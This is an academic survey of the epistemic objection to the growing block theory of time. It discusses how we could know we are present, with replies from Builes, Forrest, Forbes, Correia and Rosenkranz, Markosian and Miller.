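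Markosian, in *The Growing Block, the Epistemic Objection, and Zombie Parrots*, suggests that every experience may come with the impression that it is present, and that this impression is evidence that it is. For most people, that may be enough to justify believing that they are present. But someone who justifiably believes the growing block theory also believes that the great majority of conscious beings are in the past and are misled by the same impression. This belief defeats the evidence, just as learning that most brains are in vats would defeat even good evidence that you are not in one. On Markosian's account, only growing block theorists lose their justification for believing that they are present.

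This is a better use of the slice count than Sider's, because it doesn't require Caesar's experience to match ours. *What Is It Like to Be Past?* gives the example that if 90% of people have been hallucinating lately, I have reason to distrust my eyes, even if they all saw different things. It adds that I would be justified in trusting my eyes again if I myself had never hallucinated. Acquaintance with presentness is meant to restore my justification for believing that I am present in the same way.

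Another reason to doubt the comparison with vats is that Caesar's being past is no evidence about whether I am past too. If I found out that my neighbours were brains in vats, I would learn something about how common vats are, and so about my own chances of being in one. But Caesar is past because we come after him, and he would be past whether or not anything comes after us. Adding more mistaken Romans therefore doesn't help us learn whether the block extends beyond today. On this view, the growing block theory is worrying because it allows for reality after us at all, and we can't work out how likely that is from the majority who came before us.

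### Builes's two rooms

Builes drops the differences in experience and asks what follows if Elga's principle does apply. There are two rooms with identical interiors. One person lives in the first room and, later, an indistinguishable person lives in the second. The first room has a "1" on the outside and the second has a "2". You know all this, but you don't know which person you are. How confident should you be that you will see a "1" when you step outside?

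For an eternalist, both people exist and the answer is 0.5. A growing block theorist must also consider that the block may not have reached the second room. Let *g* be the credence that it hasn't, and suppose *g* = 0.2. If only the first room exists, you are certainly in it. The remaining 0.8 is your credence that both rooms exist, and Elga's principle splits it equally between them. Your credence that you are in the first room is therefore 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, or in general (1 + *g*)/2.

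Builes adds the shrinking block theory, on which the present and future exist but the past does not, so reality shrinks over time. On this theory, the *first* room may no longer exist. If *s* is the credence that only the second room still exists, the chance of being in the first room is (1 − *s*)/2, which is 0.4 when *s* = 0.2.

You step outside and see a "1". If you started with equal credence in the three theories, you should now favour the growing block, because what you saw was most likely if that theory is true. Dividing 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 by their sum gives the middle column of results below.

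| Theory | Chance of being in room 1 | Credence after seeing "1" | The same, weighting by observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing block | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Eternalism | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Shrinking block | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Builes concludes that a growing block theorist could treat the epistemic objection as a chance to test the theory by experiment. People often lose track of the day. If you wake up unsure whether it is Wednesday or Thursday, learning that it is Wednesday is evidence for the growing block.

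The last column, which Builes does not calculate, uses a different rule. Some philosophers think that your own existence should make you favour hypotheses with more observers in your situation. Before you look outside, this rule favours eternalism over the growing block by 2 to 1.8, because there is a 20% chance that the growing block contains only one observer. Seeing a "1" then brings the two theories back to even odds, and seeing a "2" would favour eternalism, so neither observation favours the growing block.

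Builes also allows for compartmentalized conditionalization, a rule Builes has defended elsewhere. Under this rule, learning only where you are should never change your opinion of what the world contains. A "1" still counts against the shrinking block, because it rules out the hypothesis that the first room has gone, and a "2" still counts against the growing block. But a "1" rules out no version of the growing block theory or eternalism, so it does not favour the growing block over eternalism. The final probabilities are therefore the same as those from weighting by observers.

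The small size of the effect is also a problem. Builes suggests setting *g* to the time between the two rooms divided by the time from the first room to the end of time. With the rooms a day apart and the end five days after the first, *g* is 0.2. But if the universe has ten billion years left, waking up on a Wednesday instead of a Thursday improves the odds of the growing block by only about one part in four trillion. If time has no end, *g* is zero. Builes replies that cosmologists disagree about whether time will end, so we should give some credence to a finite future, which keeps *g* above zero. It will still be tiny. The suggested value also assumes that the edge is equally likely to be anywhere, and that kind of assumption is what makes the size count doubtful.

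### Doomsday, simulations and other worlds

The two-room case is a small version of the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter devised and John Leslie developed. The doomsday argument starts from our place in the order of human births. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Our place is unremarkable if there will be 200 billion people in total but surprisingly early if there will be 200 trillion, so it is evidence for the smaller total. Likewise, when a growing block theorist sees the "1", their credence that the block has not reached the second room rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.6, or one third.

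This is the opposite of Braddon-Mitchell's conclusion that much of reality is probably later than us. The doomsday argument concerns the total number of people who will ever live, including future people, whether or not they exist yet, whereas the epistemic objection concerns how many slices already exist. Weighting by observers cancels the shift in both cases and returns the growing block theorist's credence to 0.2.

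In his simulation argument (2003), Nick Bostrom reasons that if advanced civilisations run enormous numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours, then most people with such experiences are simulated, and we should think that we probably are too. This resembles the slice count because both compare many thinkers, only a few of whom are in the favoured position. Bostrom doesn't require the thinkers to be exact duplicates. In his example, if some percentage of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect, that percentage should be your credence that you carry it, however different your life is from theirs.

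That doesn't rescue Sider's comparison with Washington, because the differences between him and us are evidence about who is at the edge. Washington lives in 1776 and we live later, so we already know he isn't at the edge, whereas nobody can pick out the carriers of the DNA by looking at their lives. The numbers in Bostrom's argument also depend on what future civilisations can and will do, while those in the argument against the growing block come from past people, whose existence is part of the growing block theory.

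Lewis's question about how we know that our world is the actual one, which was Bourne's model for the Present Problem, doesn't depend on counting worlds. Although there are infinitely many of Lewis's worlds, the imagined elder sister is enough on her own to raise the doubt, so the question is closer to the safety argument than to any argument about probability. Her mistake differs from Caesar's, because he was right in 49 BC and became wrong without changing his mind. She was never right, since which world is actual doesn't change.

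## Replies that change what the past is like

Caesar can become wrong without changing his mind only if, two thousand years later, he still holds his belief from 49 BC. On Broad's account of becoming past, he does. Several growing block theorists have given up this part of Broad's account.

### The dead past hypothesis

Peter Forrest proposed that past people exist but that only people at the edge of reality are alive and conscious. On this dead past hypothesis, Caesar is still standing in the Rubicon, but he feels and thinks nothing. Anyone who is conscious is therefore at the edge. Since we know that we are conscious, we can infer that we are present.

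Forrest has to explain why consciousness stops when the edge moves on. According to Miller, he thinks consciousness depends on incomplete causal processes, in which the cause exists but its effect does not. These processes occur only at the edge, because later slices supply the missing effects. Braddon-Mitchell, quoted by Heathwood, described consciousness on this view as a by-product of a "causal frisson" where being meets non-being.

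Braddon-Mitchell replied that, given special relativity, Forrest's view removes doubt about whether we are in the present but creates doubt about whether other people are conscious. In relativity, observers who move relative to one another disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and no experiment can show that one of them is right. If reality nonetheless has a single edge running through the whole universe, we can't tell exactly where it runs. You are conscious, so on Forrest's view the edge runs through you. But it may already have passed the moment in your colleague's life that you take to be happening now, in which case the colleague you think you are talking to is no more conscious than Caesar is.

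The possible error is small, though. Two events can be simultaneous for some observer only if light could not travel from one to the other, so the uncertainty about a colleague three metres away is about ten nanoseconds in either direction. If the edge obeys the same limit, it passes through your colleague's life within ten nanoseconds of the moment you have in mind, and your colleague is conscious at the moment it passes through. For an astronaut on Mars the uncertainty is between three and twenty-two minutes, but the doubt is still only about which moment of the astronaut's life is conscious.

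Forrest (2004), in *The real but dead past*, answered more boldly that relativity supports either the growing block theory or presentism over the view that past and future are both real. Philosophers more often cite relativity against both theories, because a privileged present seems to require absolute simultaneity, which relativity does without. Even if Forrest is right, his conclusion supports presentism as much as the growing block theory, and it doesn't establish where the edge of the block is.

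Fabrice Correia and Sven Rosenkranz later tried to do without a universal edge. On their version, what exists as of a given place and time includes its causal past and everything that no light signal could connect with it (summarised in Mariani and Torrengo 2021, *The Shape of Things to Come*). All of your colleague's doubtful nanoseconds then exist as of you. But something can also exist as of your colleague, who exists as of you, without existing as of you. Mauro Dorato and Carl Hoefer consider this too serious a drawback.

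### Wet but not conscious

Heathwood left the physics alone and asked what makes statements about the past true. Compare these two:

- Caesar was wet when he crossed the Rubicon.
- Caesar was conscious when he crossed the Rubicon.

On the growing block theory, the statement that Caesar was wet in 49 BC is true because the block contains a wet Caesar at that date. One would expect a conscious Caesar to make true the statement that he was conscious, but on the dead past hypothesis the block doesn't contain one. Likewise, Socrates was both fat and alive when the Athenians sentenced him to death, and the block still contains a fat Socrates but not a living one. So either the statement that Caesar was conscious is false or something else makes it true. Presentists have to find substitutes of this kind, and the growing block theory was supposed to make them unnecessary. Heathwood concludes that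 Forrest has given up the theory's main advantage over presentism.

The growing block theory keeps some of its advantage over presentism even if the past is dead. "I admire Socrates" is also hard for presentists to explain, because it seems to need someone for me to admire, and a dead Socrates is enough to meet that need.

Forrest replied in 2006 that Heathwood had required the wrong kind of uniformity. On Forrest's account, a past-tensed statement should have the same kind of truthmaker as its present-tensed version had. "Caesar was wet" requires a wet Caesar, just as "Caesar is wet" did. "Caesar is conscious" required certain events in Caesar's brain and the absence of their effects. "Caesar was conscious" requires those same brain events and the fact that none of their effects occurs at that time or earlier.

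Miller objects by imagining that God creates a block that already contains Caesar's crossing and the days after it, and then lets the block grow. The block contains the brain events, and none of their effects occurs at the same time or earlier, so Forrest's truthmaker exists. But Caesar was never at the edge, so on Forrest's view he was never conscious. The truthmaker therefore fails to guarantee the truth of the claim it is supposed to make true. Forrest would have to say that God couldn't create such a block, and it is hard to see why not. Miller adds that the hypothesis rules out conscious time travellers to the past. If a conscious thought had an earlier effect, that effect would already exist when the thought occurred, so the process would not be incomplete.

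### Forbes's repair

Forbes (2015), in *The Growing Block's Past Problems*, defends a dead past on different grounds. Forbes argues that people act and undergo processes only when nothing comes later, because past events are finished and no longer going on. Marie Curie's discovery of radium in 1898, for example, is finished, so she is no longer discovering it. Past people are not conscious either, because consciousness depends on processes such as the supply of oxygen to the brain.

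This lets Forbes keep more of Broad's view than one might expect. Curie's 1898 slice stops being active when 1899 arrives, but it doesn't change in itself. In the same way, Tom Smith stopped being the youngest son when his parents had another boy. Treating activity as relational also explains why activity and the edge of the block always go together, which would be a mystery if presentness were a further quality that events have and then lose.

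Braddon-Mitchell had mocked Forrest's past people as zombies. Forbes points out that a philosopher's zombie behaves exactly as we do without being conscious, whereas Curie is dead and isn't behaving at all. Forbes finds it stranger to say that people who have died are conscious and convinced that they are present.

Forbes answers Heathwood by saying that when we use the past tense, we consider an earlier time as if nothing came after it, much as we can consider a merely possible world as if it were actual. Considered this way, 49 BC contains a Caesar who is both wet and conscious, so the same method makes both of Heathwood's statements true. Considered as it now is, with two thousand years after it, 49 BC contains a Caesar who is wet but not conscious. Forbes thinks that this second way of speaking matters only to philosophers, so no common-sense belief depends on it. Unlike presentism, Forbes's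 view also includes a Caesar for the statements to be about.

The repair works, but it relies heavily on the "as if". Crossing a river is an activity, so on this view 49 BC as it now stands doesn't contain even a crossing, and the same goes for almost everything historians write about. Forbes also has to add that 49 BC really was once the edge of the block. Otherwise, if God had created the block ready-made, "Caesar was conscious" would count as true when it is false. Whether 49 BC was ever the edge depends on how the block grew, which the block as it now stands doesn't settle. Forbes replies that presentists also believe that what exists has changed, so both sides need facts of this kind.

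Sleep raises a further difficulty, because people keep their beliefs when they are unconscious. Russell's safety argument is about belief, and an unconscious Caesar might still believe that he is present. Forbes raised this with Forrest when they discussed a later paper, on Napoleon's delusion. By then Forrest had rejected an earlier solution of his own and held that someone is a conscious self only as long as no later conscious states exist. He answered that Caesar's unconscious thoughts exist but are not really Caesar's, because consciousness divides into separate minds only at the edge. This answer avoids the conclusion that people in the past are mistaken only by accepting that the past contains thoughts that belong to no one.

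### Acquaintance with presentness

*What Is It Like to Be Past?* also separates Caesar's experience from ours, but it leaves him conscious and denies that he is still acquainted with the presentness of his experiences. Braddon-Mitchell wanted a guarantee that we are present, and the paper distinguishes two kinds. The first is that "I am present", in the indexical sense, is trivially true whenever anyone thinks it. This is no use for knowledge, just as someone who believes every fortune cookie from a restaurant that prints only logical truths will always be right but never reasonable. The second kind is useful for knowledge, and the paper relies on acquaintance to provide it.

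According to the paper, we can't compare past and present pains because nobody has ever described a past one. Caesar can't describe his, because "his days of describing are over." A follower of Broad can't say this, since on Broad's view Caesar is still describing whatever he described in 49 BC. Here the acquaintance reply seems to draw on the dead past hypothesis.

### Nero no longer believes it

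Correia and Rosenkranz think none of this is necessary. Their version of the growing block theory, which they presented in 2013 and developed in a 2018 book, *Nothing to Come*, rests on two principles: nothing ever goes out of existence, and every moment is new when it comes, so nothing later than it exists then. Neither principle implies that whatever was going on is still going on.

Correia and Rosenkranz consider it a caricature to picture reality as a multi-storey building where everything that ever happened on the lower floors is still happening there. In their answer about Nero, which Markosian quotes at length, Nero exists, but it doesn't follow that he still believes he is at the edge. We can say only that he once believed it and was right at the time. Similarly, it is true that Margaret Thatcher was crushing unions but false that she is crushing them. They therefore reject the persistence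 premise of the safety argument without relying on any theory of what consciousness requires.

They also argue that even if Nero did still believe it, he would not be mistaken. Miller explains this in *Times, Locations, and the Epistemic Objection* with the example of Marta, who is sitting in a train at Barcelona station and believes that the train is still in Barcelona. An hour later the train has left. We don't conclude that her belief has become false, because we judge it by where the train was when she had it. Nero's belief should also be judged by how things were when he had it, and at that point his time was the edge of the block.

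This also gives them an account of how we know where the edge is. Every time is the latest one when it comes, so whatever is happening is happening at the edge. You can tell in the ordinary way that you are reading. It follows that the edge is here, because if it had moved on to 2115, you would no longer be reading. Correia and Rosenkranz's *Return of the living dead* (2015), a reply to further criticism from Braddon-Mitchell, repeats that we might "easily" come to know that we are on the edge.

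Tim Button had defended a similar view, which he called no-futurism, in 2006. He held that things are real only *as of* a time, and that this relation runs one way. Caesar is real as of our time, but we are not real as of his. As of 49 BC nothing later is real, so Caesar's belief that he is at the edge is correct as of then. Jonathan Tallant objected in 2007 that this view still includes many times like the present, so the sceptical question still arises. Button answered that Tallant had overlooked the one-way relation. That reply is fair if we may judge Caesar's belief only as of 49 BC, but Caesar is also real as of now, and we can still ask what he is like as of now.

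### What are they doing?

Miller raises the same question against Correia and Rosenkranz by distinguishing a time from a location in the block. "At noon" can mean "when it is noon", in which case noon is the edge. It can also pick out the noon slice of the block, as "at Sydney" picks out a city. We can ask what that slice is like when it is noon and what it is like at three o'clock, when noon is no longer the edge.

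Suppose Freddie is in the Australian village of Bundanoon, where it is raining, and believes it is raining. Annie is in Sydney, where it is dry. She should judge Freddie's belief by the weather in Bundanoon, but she needn't go there to do it. Similarly, we can judge Nero's belief by the facts at his location without pretending that it is still the first century. His location is not at the edge, so his belief is false. The Marta example doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what was true when she had her belief.

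Correia and Rosenkranz can refuse to speak of how past locations *are*, as opposed to how they were. Forbes argues that this refusal fits badly with the rest of their view. Suppose someone lists the female scientists who exist, in the tenseless sense, and includes Ada Lovelace and Marie Curie. If asked what each of them is doing, Correia and Rosenkranz must say that the question makes no sense for Curie, although she is on the list. If we can ask what there is without regard to tense, it is hard to see why we can't ask what it is like. Forbes would rather answer that Curie isn't doing anything. Miller agrees that the question makes sense, but thinks it "madness" to suppose that people at a past location have different properties depending on what time it is.

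The slogan for Correia and Rosenkranz's approach is "taking tense seriously". In *Taking Tense Seriously Cannot Help the Growing Block*, Dyke (2023) argues that the slogan can be read as a claim about language or about reality, and that neither reading helps. She argues that the claim about language implies nothing about what time is like, and that the claim about reality does little more than restate their theory.

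It is also unclear whether Correia and Rosenkranz are defending the theory that Braddon-Mitchell attacked. Meyer (2019), in a review of their book *Nothing to Come*, thinks they escape the objection because they posit no objective present, only a growing stock of things. Miller doubts this reading. If "present" were merely indexical, Nero could go on truly believing that he is present, whereas Correia and Rosenkranz deny that he goes on believing anything. Miller takes them to posit an objective present, which is the newest time.

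### Temporal parts and parrots

Markosian suspects that the two sides are talking past each other because they disagree about how things persist. According to four-dimensionalists, Nero is spread out in time and has a temporal part at each moment of his life, as a road has a part in each town it runs through. He believes something at a moment by having a part at that moment that believes it. If the block consists of such parts, the part that believed it was present still exists and still believes this, but is now wrong, and taking tense seriously doesn't change what that part is like.

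Three-dimensionalists hold instead that Nero has no temporal parts and was wholly present at each moment of his life. No part of him is then left in the past to be mistaken, so Markosian thinks Correia and Rosenkranz's reply succeeds on this view. He advises them to say that they are three-dimensionalists, though they should perhaps stop talking about a block and call their theory the "Growing Ontology View".

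This view implies that past animals are peculiar. Polly is a parrot who died long ago and, since nothing goes out of existence, still exists. She isn't alive, but she isn't a dead body either, because her body has decomposed. Correia and Rosenkranz say that she is at least still a parrot. Markosian replies that a parrot is an organism with a certain sort of DNA, and Polly no longer has any. She seems to be neither alive nor dead, neither green nor not green, and not even a parrot, and so to have no properties at all. Markosian's solution is to give her past-tensed properties, such as having been alive and having been a parrot. Correia and Rosenkranz respond to Markosian, Miller and Dyke in *Replies to Critics* (2021).

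Polly's new properties should worry a growing block theorist, because some presentists explain truths about the past in almost the same way. They say that the *world* now has the property of having contained a parrot. If having-been properties are enough to explain these truths, it is not obvious why we also need to say that Polly exists.

### Miller's dilemma

Miller turns this worry into a dilemma for every reply that separates past from present experience. Suppose that on Monday it seemed to Sam that he was in the objective present. On Friday, "it seemed to Sam that he was in the objective present" is true. Perhaps Sam makes it true, because back in Monday's slice it still seems so to him. Statements about the past then have the same sort of truthmakers as statements about the present, which was the attraction of the theory. But Sam's experience on Monday is just as it was when Monday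 was the edge, and the epistemic objection applies. If it no longer seems any way to Sam, something else has to make the statement true, and Miller argues that a presentist can use each of the alternatives more cheaply:

- **The present state of the world.** The world now has the property of having contained Sam's experience. Presentists can say this too, without paying for a block.
- **A second dimension of time.** Every stage of the block's growth exists in "hyper-time", so Monday's stage, with Monday as its edge, is on permanent record there. A presentist needs only one slice at each moment of hyper-time. The growing block theorist needs a whole block, and only its last slice does any work.
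- **Nothing.** It is enough that something made "it seems to Sam that he is in the objective present" true on Monday. Miller finds this a hefty cost, but a presentist who accepts it has fewer things to believe in.

Cameron's moving spotlight theory suggests another option. A cloth can be polka-dotted, which describes its whole surface, and Caesar might likewise have a property that describes his whole life. Together with his age, this property would fix how he is now and how he was. But a cloth is polka-dotted because it is red in some places and white in others. If Caesar has his property because he is thinking at one location in the block and wading at another, his experience at those locations hasn't changed. If he has it without being any particular way at either location, then the Caesar who exists has no height, mass or thoughts, and he is hardly more useful than the stand-ins that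 presentists offer.

Miller calls the original growing block theory the growing salami and the revised version, in which the past loses some of its features, the shrivelling sausage. The more features the past loses, the easier it is to tell that we are not in it, but the less we gain by believing that it exists. Miller is an eternalist and accepts neither theory, but thinks that anyone drawn to the shrivelling sausage should be a presentist.

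Forbes's version fares better here than most because Caesar himself still exists, and is still wet, so our statements can be about him. A presentist has to find another way for the name "Caesar" to refer. This advantage is smaller than the one Broad offered, since Broad's block also contained the crossing. In *The Growing Block Theory and the Epistemic Objection*, Xie agrees that these replies turn the theory into a kind of presentism, and recommends keeping Broad's past as it was and admitting that we don't know which time is the objective present.
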